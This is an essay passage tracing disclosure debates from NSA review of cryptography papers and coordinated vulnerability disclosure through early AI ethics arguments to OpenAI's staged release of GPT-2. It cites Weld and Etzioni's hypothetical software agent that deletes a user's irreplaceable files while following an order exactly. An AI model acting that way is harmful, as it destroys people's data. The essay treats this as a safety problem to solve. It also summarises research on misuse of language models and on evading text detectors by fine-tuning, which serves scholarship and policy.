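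A dispute that year exposed the scheme's main weakness, which was that it depended on consent. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption. Xerox had shown it to the government while seeking an export licence, and company officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish it. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. A colleague whom Merkle had asked for comments passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that Gilmore faced no criminal charge. The NSA said at the time that it approved about 93% of the papers it received, but the scheme could still fail to contain the few that mattered most to the agency.

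Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He said the damage had been smaller than he feared because people outside government were slow to adopt strong codes. Given the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption into use. Hellman also had regrets, although he had largely turned out to be right. He concluded that he had followed his ego and found reasons afterwards, and that he would have done the same if the work had been as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

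### Software flaws and full disclosure

Cryptographers had argued over general ideas, which no one could repair or recall. A software flaw, by contrast, is a mistake in a particular program, and the program's maker, or vendor, can often correct it. In the 1980s, a person who found a flaw could write to the vendor privately, but the vendor had little reason to hurry, because repairs cost money and customers who didn't know about a flaw did not complain.

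In November 1988, a program written by a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, spread through the early internet by exploiting flaws in common software and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT gave people who found flaws a place to report them privately. It passed the reports to vendors and warned the public, usually once a repair was ready. But CERT had no power to make a vendor act, and critics complained that it waited too long to publish and then published too little.

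Some of these critics turned to "full disclosure", publishing everything about a flaw, often including a working attack. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, became their main outlet. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that system administrators needed the details to protect themselves, and that only embarrassment made vendors act. The main objection was that many more people can use a published attack than could have invented it. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, raised this objection in 2001 after several damaging outbreaks of malicious software, and called the practice "information anarchy".

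Both sides had a point, and the eventual compromise was to set a deadline. In 2000, CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had not fixed it. In 2010, Microsoft promoted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" to replace "responsible disclosure", partly because the older term implied that anyone who disclosed flaws differently was irresponsible.

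Google set the best-known version of the deadline in July 2014, when it created Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. The team gave every vendor 90 days to repair a flaw, then published the details. In January 2015, it published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft objected that Project Zero had put customers at risk to make a point. The next month, Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a repair already scheduled.

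### How coordinated disclosure works

The usual process has six steps:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and works out how to trigger it reliably.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it and a date for publication.
3. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a repair, called a patch.
5. The vendor distributes the patch, and users install it.
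6. The researcher publishes the details, so that others can check the repair and look for similar mistakes.

Researchers can do some of the checking before they report a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of a programme that uses AI to find software flaws, describes how the company reproduces each suspected flaw, reassesses its severity and checks for an existing fix before writing to the software's maintainers. A false report takes up time that maintainers could have spent on a real one.

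Anthropic describes the industry's convention as publication after 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Suppose a researcher finds that anyone on the internet can log in to a certain home router without a password, and reports it on 1 March:

| Day | Date | If the vendor repairs the flaw | If the vendor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The researcher reports the flaw privately | The researcher reports the flaw privately |
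| 60 | 30 April | The vendor releases a patch | The researcher has sent reminders and had no reply |
| 90 | 30 May | Owners are still installing the patch, and the details stay private | The researcher publishes the details without a patch |
| 105 | 14 June | The researcher publishes the details | Attackers and owners have had the details for 15 days |

In the first case, publication comes after day 90 because the deadline is meant to produce a patch, and the vendor has met it. The extra 45 days give owners time to update. Owners learn from the patch that they need to update, but a skilled attacker can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. An owner who has not updated by 14 June is in more danger than before.

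In the second case, owners can turn off remote access or buy another router, which they had no reason to do while the flaw was secret. But attackers will learn of the flaw, and many owners never will. Owners therefore bear much of the harm when a researcher carries out a threat aimed at the vendor. The practice is easiest to defend if the threat works often enough that researchers seldom have to carry it out.

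### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to test whether disclosure speeds up patching. They found that once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports the old argument for full disclosure, that publicity makes vendors patch faster. However, the study measured the effect of publication itself, while a disclosure deadline is meant to speed up patching through the prospect of publication. Faster patching also doesn't show that fewer people suffered attacks.

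Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Both averages were within its 90-day deadline. But that deadline applied throughout the period, so its introduction cannot explain the improvement, and Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline.

### When the system works

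Coordinated disclosure requires the researcher to find someone who can repair the flaw, which is easier when only one vendor is involved. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The weakness affected products from many companies, which prepared patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky had planned to keep the details private for about a month, but other researchers worked them out and made them public within two weeks.

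The repair also has to be quick compared with how long the flaw is likely to stay secret. A router whose maker has gone out of business may never receive a patch, so delaying disclosure protects its owner only until someone else finds the flaw.

Finally, the vendor must believe that the researcher will publish. Project Zero's refusal to wait two more days for Microsoft was hard on Windows users, but it made the deadline believable to every other vendor. The cryptographers' scheme had no comparable deadline because its purpose was to protect secrets rather than to get flaws fixed. If a paper exposed a weakness in a foreign government's code, that government was the one that could fix it, and the NSA never wanted it to find out.

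## From fear of overpromising to fear of misuse, 1980 to 2018

In August 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, held its annual conference in Austin, Texas. Businesses were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules of thumb collected from human specialists, and the American and Japanese governments were funding large AI projects. Four researchers, a Pentagon research official and a journalist discussed on a panel whether the boom would end badly.

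### The 1984 panel

In a panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott, who had mocked the flattering names of programs in 1976, began by describing a worst case. In it, within five years, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work, Japan would abandon its own project, every start-up would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but he wanted researchers to guard against it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. He asked the panel about inflated expectations, the press, the funding agencies and how each researcher could survive a crash, but not about the harm that a working system might do.

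Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, raised that subject. He had just come from a seminar organised by the novelist Isaac Asimov, where members of the public tried to write a "human impact statement" for AI. Waldrop found their fears as strong as their hopes. They feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine, and he told the conference that these fears had some basis. AI researchers were designing vision systems for factory robots, governments could use large databases to harass people, and a language program might one day monitor telephone calls. The public expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists to care about toxic waste, so he asked AI researchers to take "some kind of position" as a community.

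No one on the panel took up his request. Roger Schank of Yale thought the press irrelevant and worried about big business instead. Large companies were setting up AI groups with poorly trained staff, and he expected their disappointed presidents to complain to senior defence officials. Schank also admitted that a colleague had been right to tell him, ten years earlier, that he was promising too much. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, predicted enough successes to keep government money flowing. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter, and advised researchers to say what each advance could and could not do. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that the field would lose its funding through disappointment, because customers whose systems made mistakes would become better informed. The audience asked about training,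 business and sensational journalism.

Funding fell in the late 1980s, so Drew McDermott's worry proved better founded than the reassurances. But his remedy, like Lighthill's criticism in the 1970s, gave researchers no particular reason to talk about harm. More modest claims may even have made it seem too early to discuss jobs and surveillance. Waldrop returned to both subjects in *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), an article for AAAI's magazine that begins with Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

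Exaggeration still troubled AAAI forty years later. In March 2025, the society published a report on the future of AI research that included *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The chapter makes no firm recommendations. It discusses whether expert opinion and peer-reviewed papers can have any effect against social media, and reports a survey on possible remedies. Of those who answered this part, 87% supported a campaign to educate the public, including journalists and investors, 78% supported fact-checking of AI claims organised by researchers, 74% supported public debates, and 61% supported an annual rating of the technology's maturity.

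Only 36% of the people surveyed chose to answer these questions, so those who did may have been unusually annoyed by hype. They also answered before the AI-generated proofs of 2026, so their view that people overrate AI is a poor guide to current systems. By 2025, though, AAAI had given ethics and safety a chapter of their own.

### Parnas and the software nobody could test

Some computer scientists did argue publicly about deployment in the 1980s, in a dispute over missile defence. In March 1983, President Reagan called for a system that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Under the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as "Star Wars", computers would have to detect an attack, calculate where each missile was going, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the targets.

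In May 1985, the SDI office invited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join an advisory panel on computing. Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988) that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. A computing journal reprinted the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general.

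His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a lorry on a bridge becomes slightly heavier, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and rely on mathematics for the rest. In software, one changed digit can send a program down a completely different path, so engineers cannot infer its behaviour from a few tests. Testers cannot try every path either. A program whose behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion combinations, which would take a computer 13 days to check at a million per second. With 80 conditions, it would take about 38 billion years.

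Programmers cope by testing under realistic conditions and then repairing whatever fails in use. Parnas described programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to change software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Missile defence ruled this method out:

- A realistic test would require a full-scale nuclear attack.
- The designers could not know what the enemy's decoys would look like, or which of their own sensors and weapons would survive the first minutes.
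- The battle would last an hour or so, which left no time to find an error and correct it.

Mathematical proof could not replace testing. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write one they could trust.

Parnas did not expect AI to help. He wrote that AI researchers had often made "big claims", and that whenever he examined a rule-based program closely, it handled a few obvious cases but failed in general. The program's author would demonstrate the cases that worked and leave the others to future researchers.

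Parnas was also troubled by colleagues who told him they knew the software could not work but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest when the public had agreed to the spending in the hope of a defence. He pointed out that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. That December, he told a congressional committee that the country could never have confidence in the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

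John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, disagreed. He wrote in private notes that July, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. In a December draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he accused the critics of wishful thinking, saying they wanted computer science to support positions they held for other reasons. He argued that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in the space programme, so engineers could afford to spend more on software if missile defence required it. He admitted that his impressions came from newspapers.

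The charge of bias does not fit Parnas well, given his career. The comparison with space flight also misses his main point, since NASA could fly a spacecraft, find the errors and fly again. McCarthy's objection that something very difficult may still be possible was stronger. Parnas judged the software against the president's goal, which required extremely high confidence that it would work the first time. His essays do not show that a less ambitious system could never have stopped any missiles.

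### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Parnas had allies in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war, started in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group's first decade using its archives and interviews with members. Members debated whether to argue that computerised weapons were wrong or that they would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, preferred technical arguments about the limits of computers.

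In 1984, Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman applied this approach to Strategic Computing. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, could act inappropriately in situations their designers had not anticipated, so people should not use them for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. Drew McDermott's worst case was that the programme's machines would fail and the funding would stop, whereas CPSR most feared that the military would rely on the machines anyway.

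Some members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) lost research opportunities for speaking out, and a major computing conference refused to give the group a booth. The government still spent about $22 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative over eight years. CPSR had 3,100 paying members at its peak in 1988–89, but its numbers fell after the Cold War ended. In 1990, short of money, it accepted $275,000 for civil liberties work from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new organisation that campaigned for rights online. By 1995, membership had fallen to 1,800 and the group had largely turned away from weapons. It dissolved in 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633*.

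CPSR and Parnas could be much more specific than the researchers at Lake Como in 1972 because they were discussing a particular system with a stated purpose. But engineers can answer an argument about unreliability by building something more reliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's objections were moral, so a more reliable system would not have answered them.

### Weld and Etzioni's call for careful agents

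In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to make avoiding harm a technical problem within AI. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that deletes irreplaceable files when a user tells it to free some disk space. Both machines, like Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, cause harm while following their instructions exactly.

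Their solution applied to planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They gave the planner two kinds of instruction about a condition *C*. *W*₀ is the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*ⱼ is the state after the *j*th of its *n* actions.

- A plan satisfies **dont-disturb(*C*)** if every instance of *C* that holds in *W*₀ also holds in *W*ⱼ, for every *j* from 1 to *n*. The agent may not break the condition even for a moment.
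- A plan satisfies **restore(*C*)** if every instance of *C* that holds in *W*₀ holds again in the final state, *W*ₙ, unless the user's goal requires otherwise. The agent may make a mess if it cleans up afterwards.

The first instruction overrides the user's order, and the order overrides the second. Neither requires the agent to fix problems that existed before it started.

Suppose *C* is the condition that each file is either still on the disk or copied to tape, and the agent must not disturb *C*. Asked to free some space, the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex and finds no copy on tape. Two of its four possible responses are unavailable. It could go ahead if the file had been missing at the start, but the file was there, and it can't prevent the harmful effect because deleting a file always removes it. It can still copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and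 look for another plan.

The method assumed an agent that knew everything relevant about its surroundings, was the only cause of change in them and could predict the result of each action. Someone also had to list in advance what the agent must not disturb. Weld and Etzioni presented the work as an illustration and left open whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm. They also considered an agent that would stop people from harming themselves and guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

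The paper's subtitle was "a call to arms", but few researchers seem to have responded quickly. In 2000, Diana Gordon published work on "Asimovian" agents, which could learn while staying within limits that a program had checked. In 2015, Weld and Etzioni signed an open letter that described AI research up to that point as mostly about techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". That description would have been hard to defend if their proposal had started a large field. The following year, researchers from Google, OpenAI and elsewhere listed harmful side effects, essentially the pothole problem, among the open problems of AI safety. Etzioni later proposed updated rules, reproduced by Robohub, the first of which makes an AI system subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.

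### The reassuring panel of 2008–2009

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni and Diana Spears (formerly Gordon). They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of modifying DNA in 1975.

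In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), welcomed the symbolic link to the biologists' meeting but emphasised that the circumstances were different. The biologists had met around the time of a moratorium on some of their experiments, while AI researchers were openly rather disappointed with their own progress. The panel was sceptical that machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent machines, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. One group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining scientists' "overall comfort". The chairs' interim report gives few reasons for that comfort apart from the field's slow progress.

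The participants were more concerned about the near future. They wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do. A second group considered whether criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software that could study a person or organisation for a long time before acting. They knew of no such case, but recommended work on defences before one appeared.

In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Within five years, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. This progress came from deep learning, a way of training neural networks with many layers. Selman noted that the field had not predicted it and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The panel had therefore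 been unconcerned partly because of a forecast that soon proved wrong. Horvitz continued the panel's work in a longer project, described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014).

### The 2015 open letter

The change of mood became public in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January and then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Galef announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AAAI's magazine printed it that winter.

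The signatories wanted researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. They mentioned an end to disease and poverty among the possible benefits, but referred only to "potential pitfalls" without naming one. Horvitz and Selman signed, as did the founders of DeepMind and Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun. The mild wording probably helped attract signatures, since the letter didn't require anyone to delay or withhold anything.

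Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants four days after the announcement. The grants were for making AI do what people want, which does not protect anyone from a person who wants to use it for harm. Selman had also touched on this problem in his slides. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder.

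### The 2017 study of faces and sexual orientation

In September 2017, two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, released a study claiming that a program could infer sexual orientation from photographs. They used an existing face-recognition network to turn each face in pictures from a dating website into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model on those numbers. Shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the program picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five photographs of each person, the program's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

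Those figures overstate how reliable the program would be in practice, because people in a real crowd are not sorted into matched pairs. In the researchers' simulation of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay, the program was right about 47 of the 100 men it rated most likely to be gay. A government that used it to hunt for gay men would accuse more straight men than gay men, even with five photographs of each man.

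Wang and Kosinski wrote that the results disturbed them and that they had hesitated to publish. They went ahead because companies and governments already used similar tools, and because people needed to know about the threat to their privacy. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American gay-rights organisations, called the research flawed and dangerous. The journal that had accepted the paper re-examined its ethics, then published it.

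Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell of Google and the psychologist Alexander Todorov criticised the capability claim in January 2018. They argued that the program was probably responding to glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle rather than the shape of the face. If so, the researchers had overstated both what faces reveal and the threat to privacy. The program could still be dangerous, because police can use a hairstyle as a clue, and officials who believe in a bad test can persecute people because of its mistakes.

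The rules of computer security gave little guidance here because, as with imitated voices, there was nothing to patch, so a 90-day delay would have achieved little. Keeping the paper secret would also have done little against a government with its own programmers, since the method used standard tools. The case for publishing was that potential victims would learn more from the paper than potential attackers would, but victims could do little with the knowledge except keep their photographs off the internet.

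### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues from universities, research groups and companies published the first broad survey of AI misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which built on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. They thought previous work had paid more attention to unintended harms, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate attacks. They considered only technology that existed or might plausibly appear within five years, and left out unemployment and accidents.

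A central concern of the report was that AI would make familiar attacks take less work. To write a convincing fraudulent email, a criminal has to research the recipient, which limits the number of victims. A program that did the research could write to thousands of people. The report also covered new attacks, such as impersonating someone with an artificial voice. It advised researchers to let possible misuse influence what they worked on, and to warn the people affected when they could foresee a harmful application.

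On openness, Brundage and colleagues suggested several arrangements for further study:

- **Risk assessment before publication.** In sensitive areas, such as research on attacking computer systems, someone would judge how much detail was safe to publish. The authors were unsure whether this would be premature in 2018.
- **Central access.** Companies would offer some systems only as online services. The authors asked how long this could last as computing power became cheaper and more people could build their own.
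- **Selective sharing.** Researchers would give some results only to organisations with good security and ethical standards. A tool that finds flaws in software, for example, could go to trusted defenders.

The paper presented these ideas as questions, and its authors disagreed on many points. They thought a combination of measures could reduce the danger from less capable attackers, but they did not expect limits on sharing code to stop determined and wealthy ones, who could steal it. A month later, another group of computer scientists proposed using peer review to make authors discuss the harm their work might do.

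Brundage and colleagues also foresaw that a company might cite misuse as a pretext for keeping something from competitors. They asked anyone who adopted new limits on publication to explain the reasons publicly, so that others could evaluate them.

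## The staged release of GPT-2 and the argument over openness, 2019 to 2021

On 14 February 2019, a year after the report on malicious use, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, feared people would use the full model to deceive others on a large scale.

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. A computer can write with one by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported record scores on several benchmarks and showed long, coherent samples, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI also admitted that it had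 chosen the samples by hand, that only about half of the attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects, and that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam or phishing messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

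### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large collection of texts written by all four sizes of the model |
| August | 774 million | A report on its findings and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing and an updated report |

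OpenAI's early announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many accounts of the release still use those numbers.

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. It adopted a plan to release progressively larger versions in May, when it judged that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for social biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. OpenAI had to negotiate with each prospective partner separately and concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone.

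### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article, had it write the rest, and asked people whether the result was credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. A person had first picked the best samples, so the test showed what a propagandist could achieve with someone selecting the output.

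Kreps and McCain then replaced the editor with a program that removed obvious rubbish. On a ten-point scale of credibility, readers gave the 355-million version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the project, describes readers who noticed factual mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model in November. But if the full model was barely more convincing, OpenAI had gained little by holding it back after August.

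OpenAI's best detector could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing about 95% of the time. That error rate would cause trouble on a real website. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of a million messages, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 9,500 of the machine's messages but also 49,500 genuine ones, so about five of every six flagged messages are genuine. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Short messages were harder to classify than long ones. Users could also make detection harder by fine-tuning GPT-2, which means training it further on a specialised set of texts. After OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detection method fell from about 84% to 76%.

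The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it quickly learned to write consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing, so an investigator could suspect a whole network of accounts if the detector flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts. Solaiman and colleagues also recommended checking information besides the text, such as how quickly an account produces it and how many accounts share an internet address.

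OpenAI looked for actual misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it found no code for doing so and only a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. IEEE Spectrum likewise knew of no widely distributed fake news article that GPT-2 had written.

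This result is hard to interpret. The delay may have discouraged people, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth the effort, since someone still had to supervise its output closely. OpenAI also admitted that it could not observe skilled criminals or governments, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. It could not measure the effect of waiting because it had no comparable model that had been released all at once.

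### The copies

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two replications by students became part of the argument over openness because the students made opposite decisions about whether to release their models.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, he decided to keep it private because he had come to think that the habit of restraint mattered more than this model. He wrote in *Addendum*, a note on the model's quality, that the model was less powerful than the original, but that releasing it might still have some effect and would undermine his message.

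In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 so that others could build on it. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. Because OpenAI had kept its training data private, they also assembled a substitute called OpenWebText. It was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

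The Brown release removed much of the reason for waiting. OpenAI had wanted to limit how many groups had such a model, but now anyone could download a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer protect anyone from a determined attacker. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had published larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release to study.

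Despite the students' success, the delay was of some use at first. Between February and August, a spammer without machine-learning skills could not simply download a model of this size. But the delay held back only the people who were least able to build a model themselves.

### The criticisms and the replies

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was using fear to attract attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the partial release an irresponsible publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before releasing the research, and that newspapers had then told readers to brace for a robot apocalypse. The Next Web also mocked the headlines, but noted that companies routinely brief reporters in advance.

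In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Lipton (2019) allowed that OpenAI's worries might be sincere, but thought the lab had a history of promoting immature work by talking about safety. One reader replied that OpenAI had claimed only to be gaining some time and starting a discussion. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. Another reader, a professor who had published on machine learning decades earlier, suggested that specialists had forgotten how remarkable writing like GPT-2's looked to everyone else.

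OpenAI's motives are unclear from the available evidence, and the company may have wanted both safety and attention. OpenAI itself believed that press coverage had prompted the forum discussions of misuse, which is the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described that summer.

Other critics were more concerned that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's capability claims without the model. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" because it slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long run. OpenAI's partnerships only partly addressed these criticisms, because they gave four institutions access to the larger models to study misuse, credulity, bias and detection rather than to check the benchmark scores.

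Lipton also thought the model was too ordinary to be worth withholding. He expected any of dozens of good laboratories to produce something like it within a month or two. OpenAI replied that it had warned people precisely because the model would be easy to copy. That is a good reason to warn people but a weaker reason to withhold the weights, unless somebody can prepare a defence before the copies appear.

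Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, made a more general case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that public awareness protects people only from the deceptive kind, because people who know about Photoshop doubt a strange photograph. Zhang considered GPT-2 deceptive, so he wanted as many people as possible to see what it could do. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

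Zhang supported his case by pointing out that the unicorns in OpenAI's sample were named for their single horn and then described as having four. He also thought the unselected samples were much worse than the chosen ones, until one of GPT-2's creators told him he had linked to the wrong page. He added a correction saying the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the chosen ones.

The same magazine published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The Cornell results are also evidence against Zhang's argument. Readers who spotted errors often believed the article anyway, so noticing errors may not be enough to protect them. But the study did not test whether using a language model makes people harder to fool.

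Much of the argument was about precedent. Zhang feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had helped the field grow. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision because of the precedent it set. According to a retrospective on 2019 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they wanted researchers to practise restraint even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

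In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) discussed a problem the 2018 report had also raised, that a company might cite danger as a pretext for withholding a system. Crootof suggested that the company could still describe what the system can do and explain why it is withholding it, so that others could ridicule a bad excuse. This helps when the excuse is plainly silly, but less so when outsiders would need the withheld model to judge whether the danger is real.

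### Testing the comparison with software flaws

People on both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure". Gokaslan objected that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought language models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that the models were dangerous and that researchers needed open access to build defences.

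Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these lessons would carry over, and built a framework for checking. It has four main parts.

Publication gives attackers little if they would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe do not count the chance that another researcher will publish it, which they reject as an excuse for publishing.

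Whether attackers can use published research depends on whether they read it, how much money and skill they would still need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. A forger, for example, can use a published detector to check each forgery before sending it.

Publishing a warning does little to produce defences if defenders already know about the danger. Otherwise, its effect depends on how many people start working on the problem and whether a good solution exists.

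One consideration in publishing research that could be misused is whether anyone can put defences in place. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required each building's owner to change the locks by hand.

A flaw in a web browser and a model that writes convincing text come out differently:

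| Question | Flaw in a web browser | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and usually easier to find than a scientific discovery | Some governments might, but few other attackers could have had the original idea |
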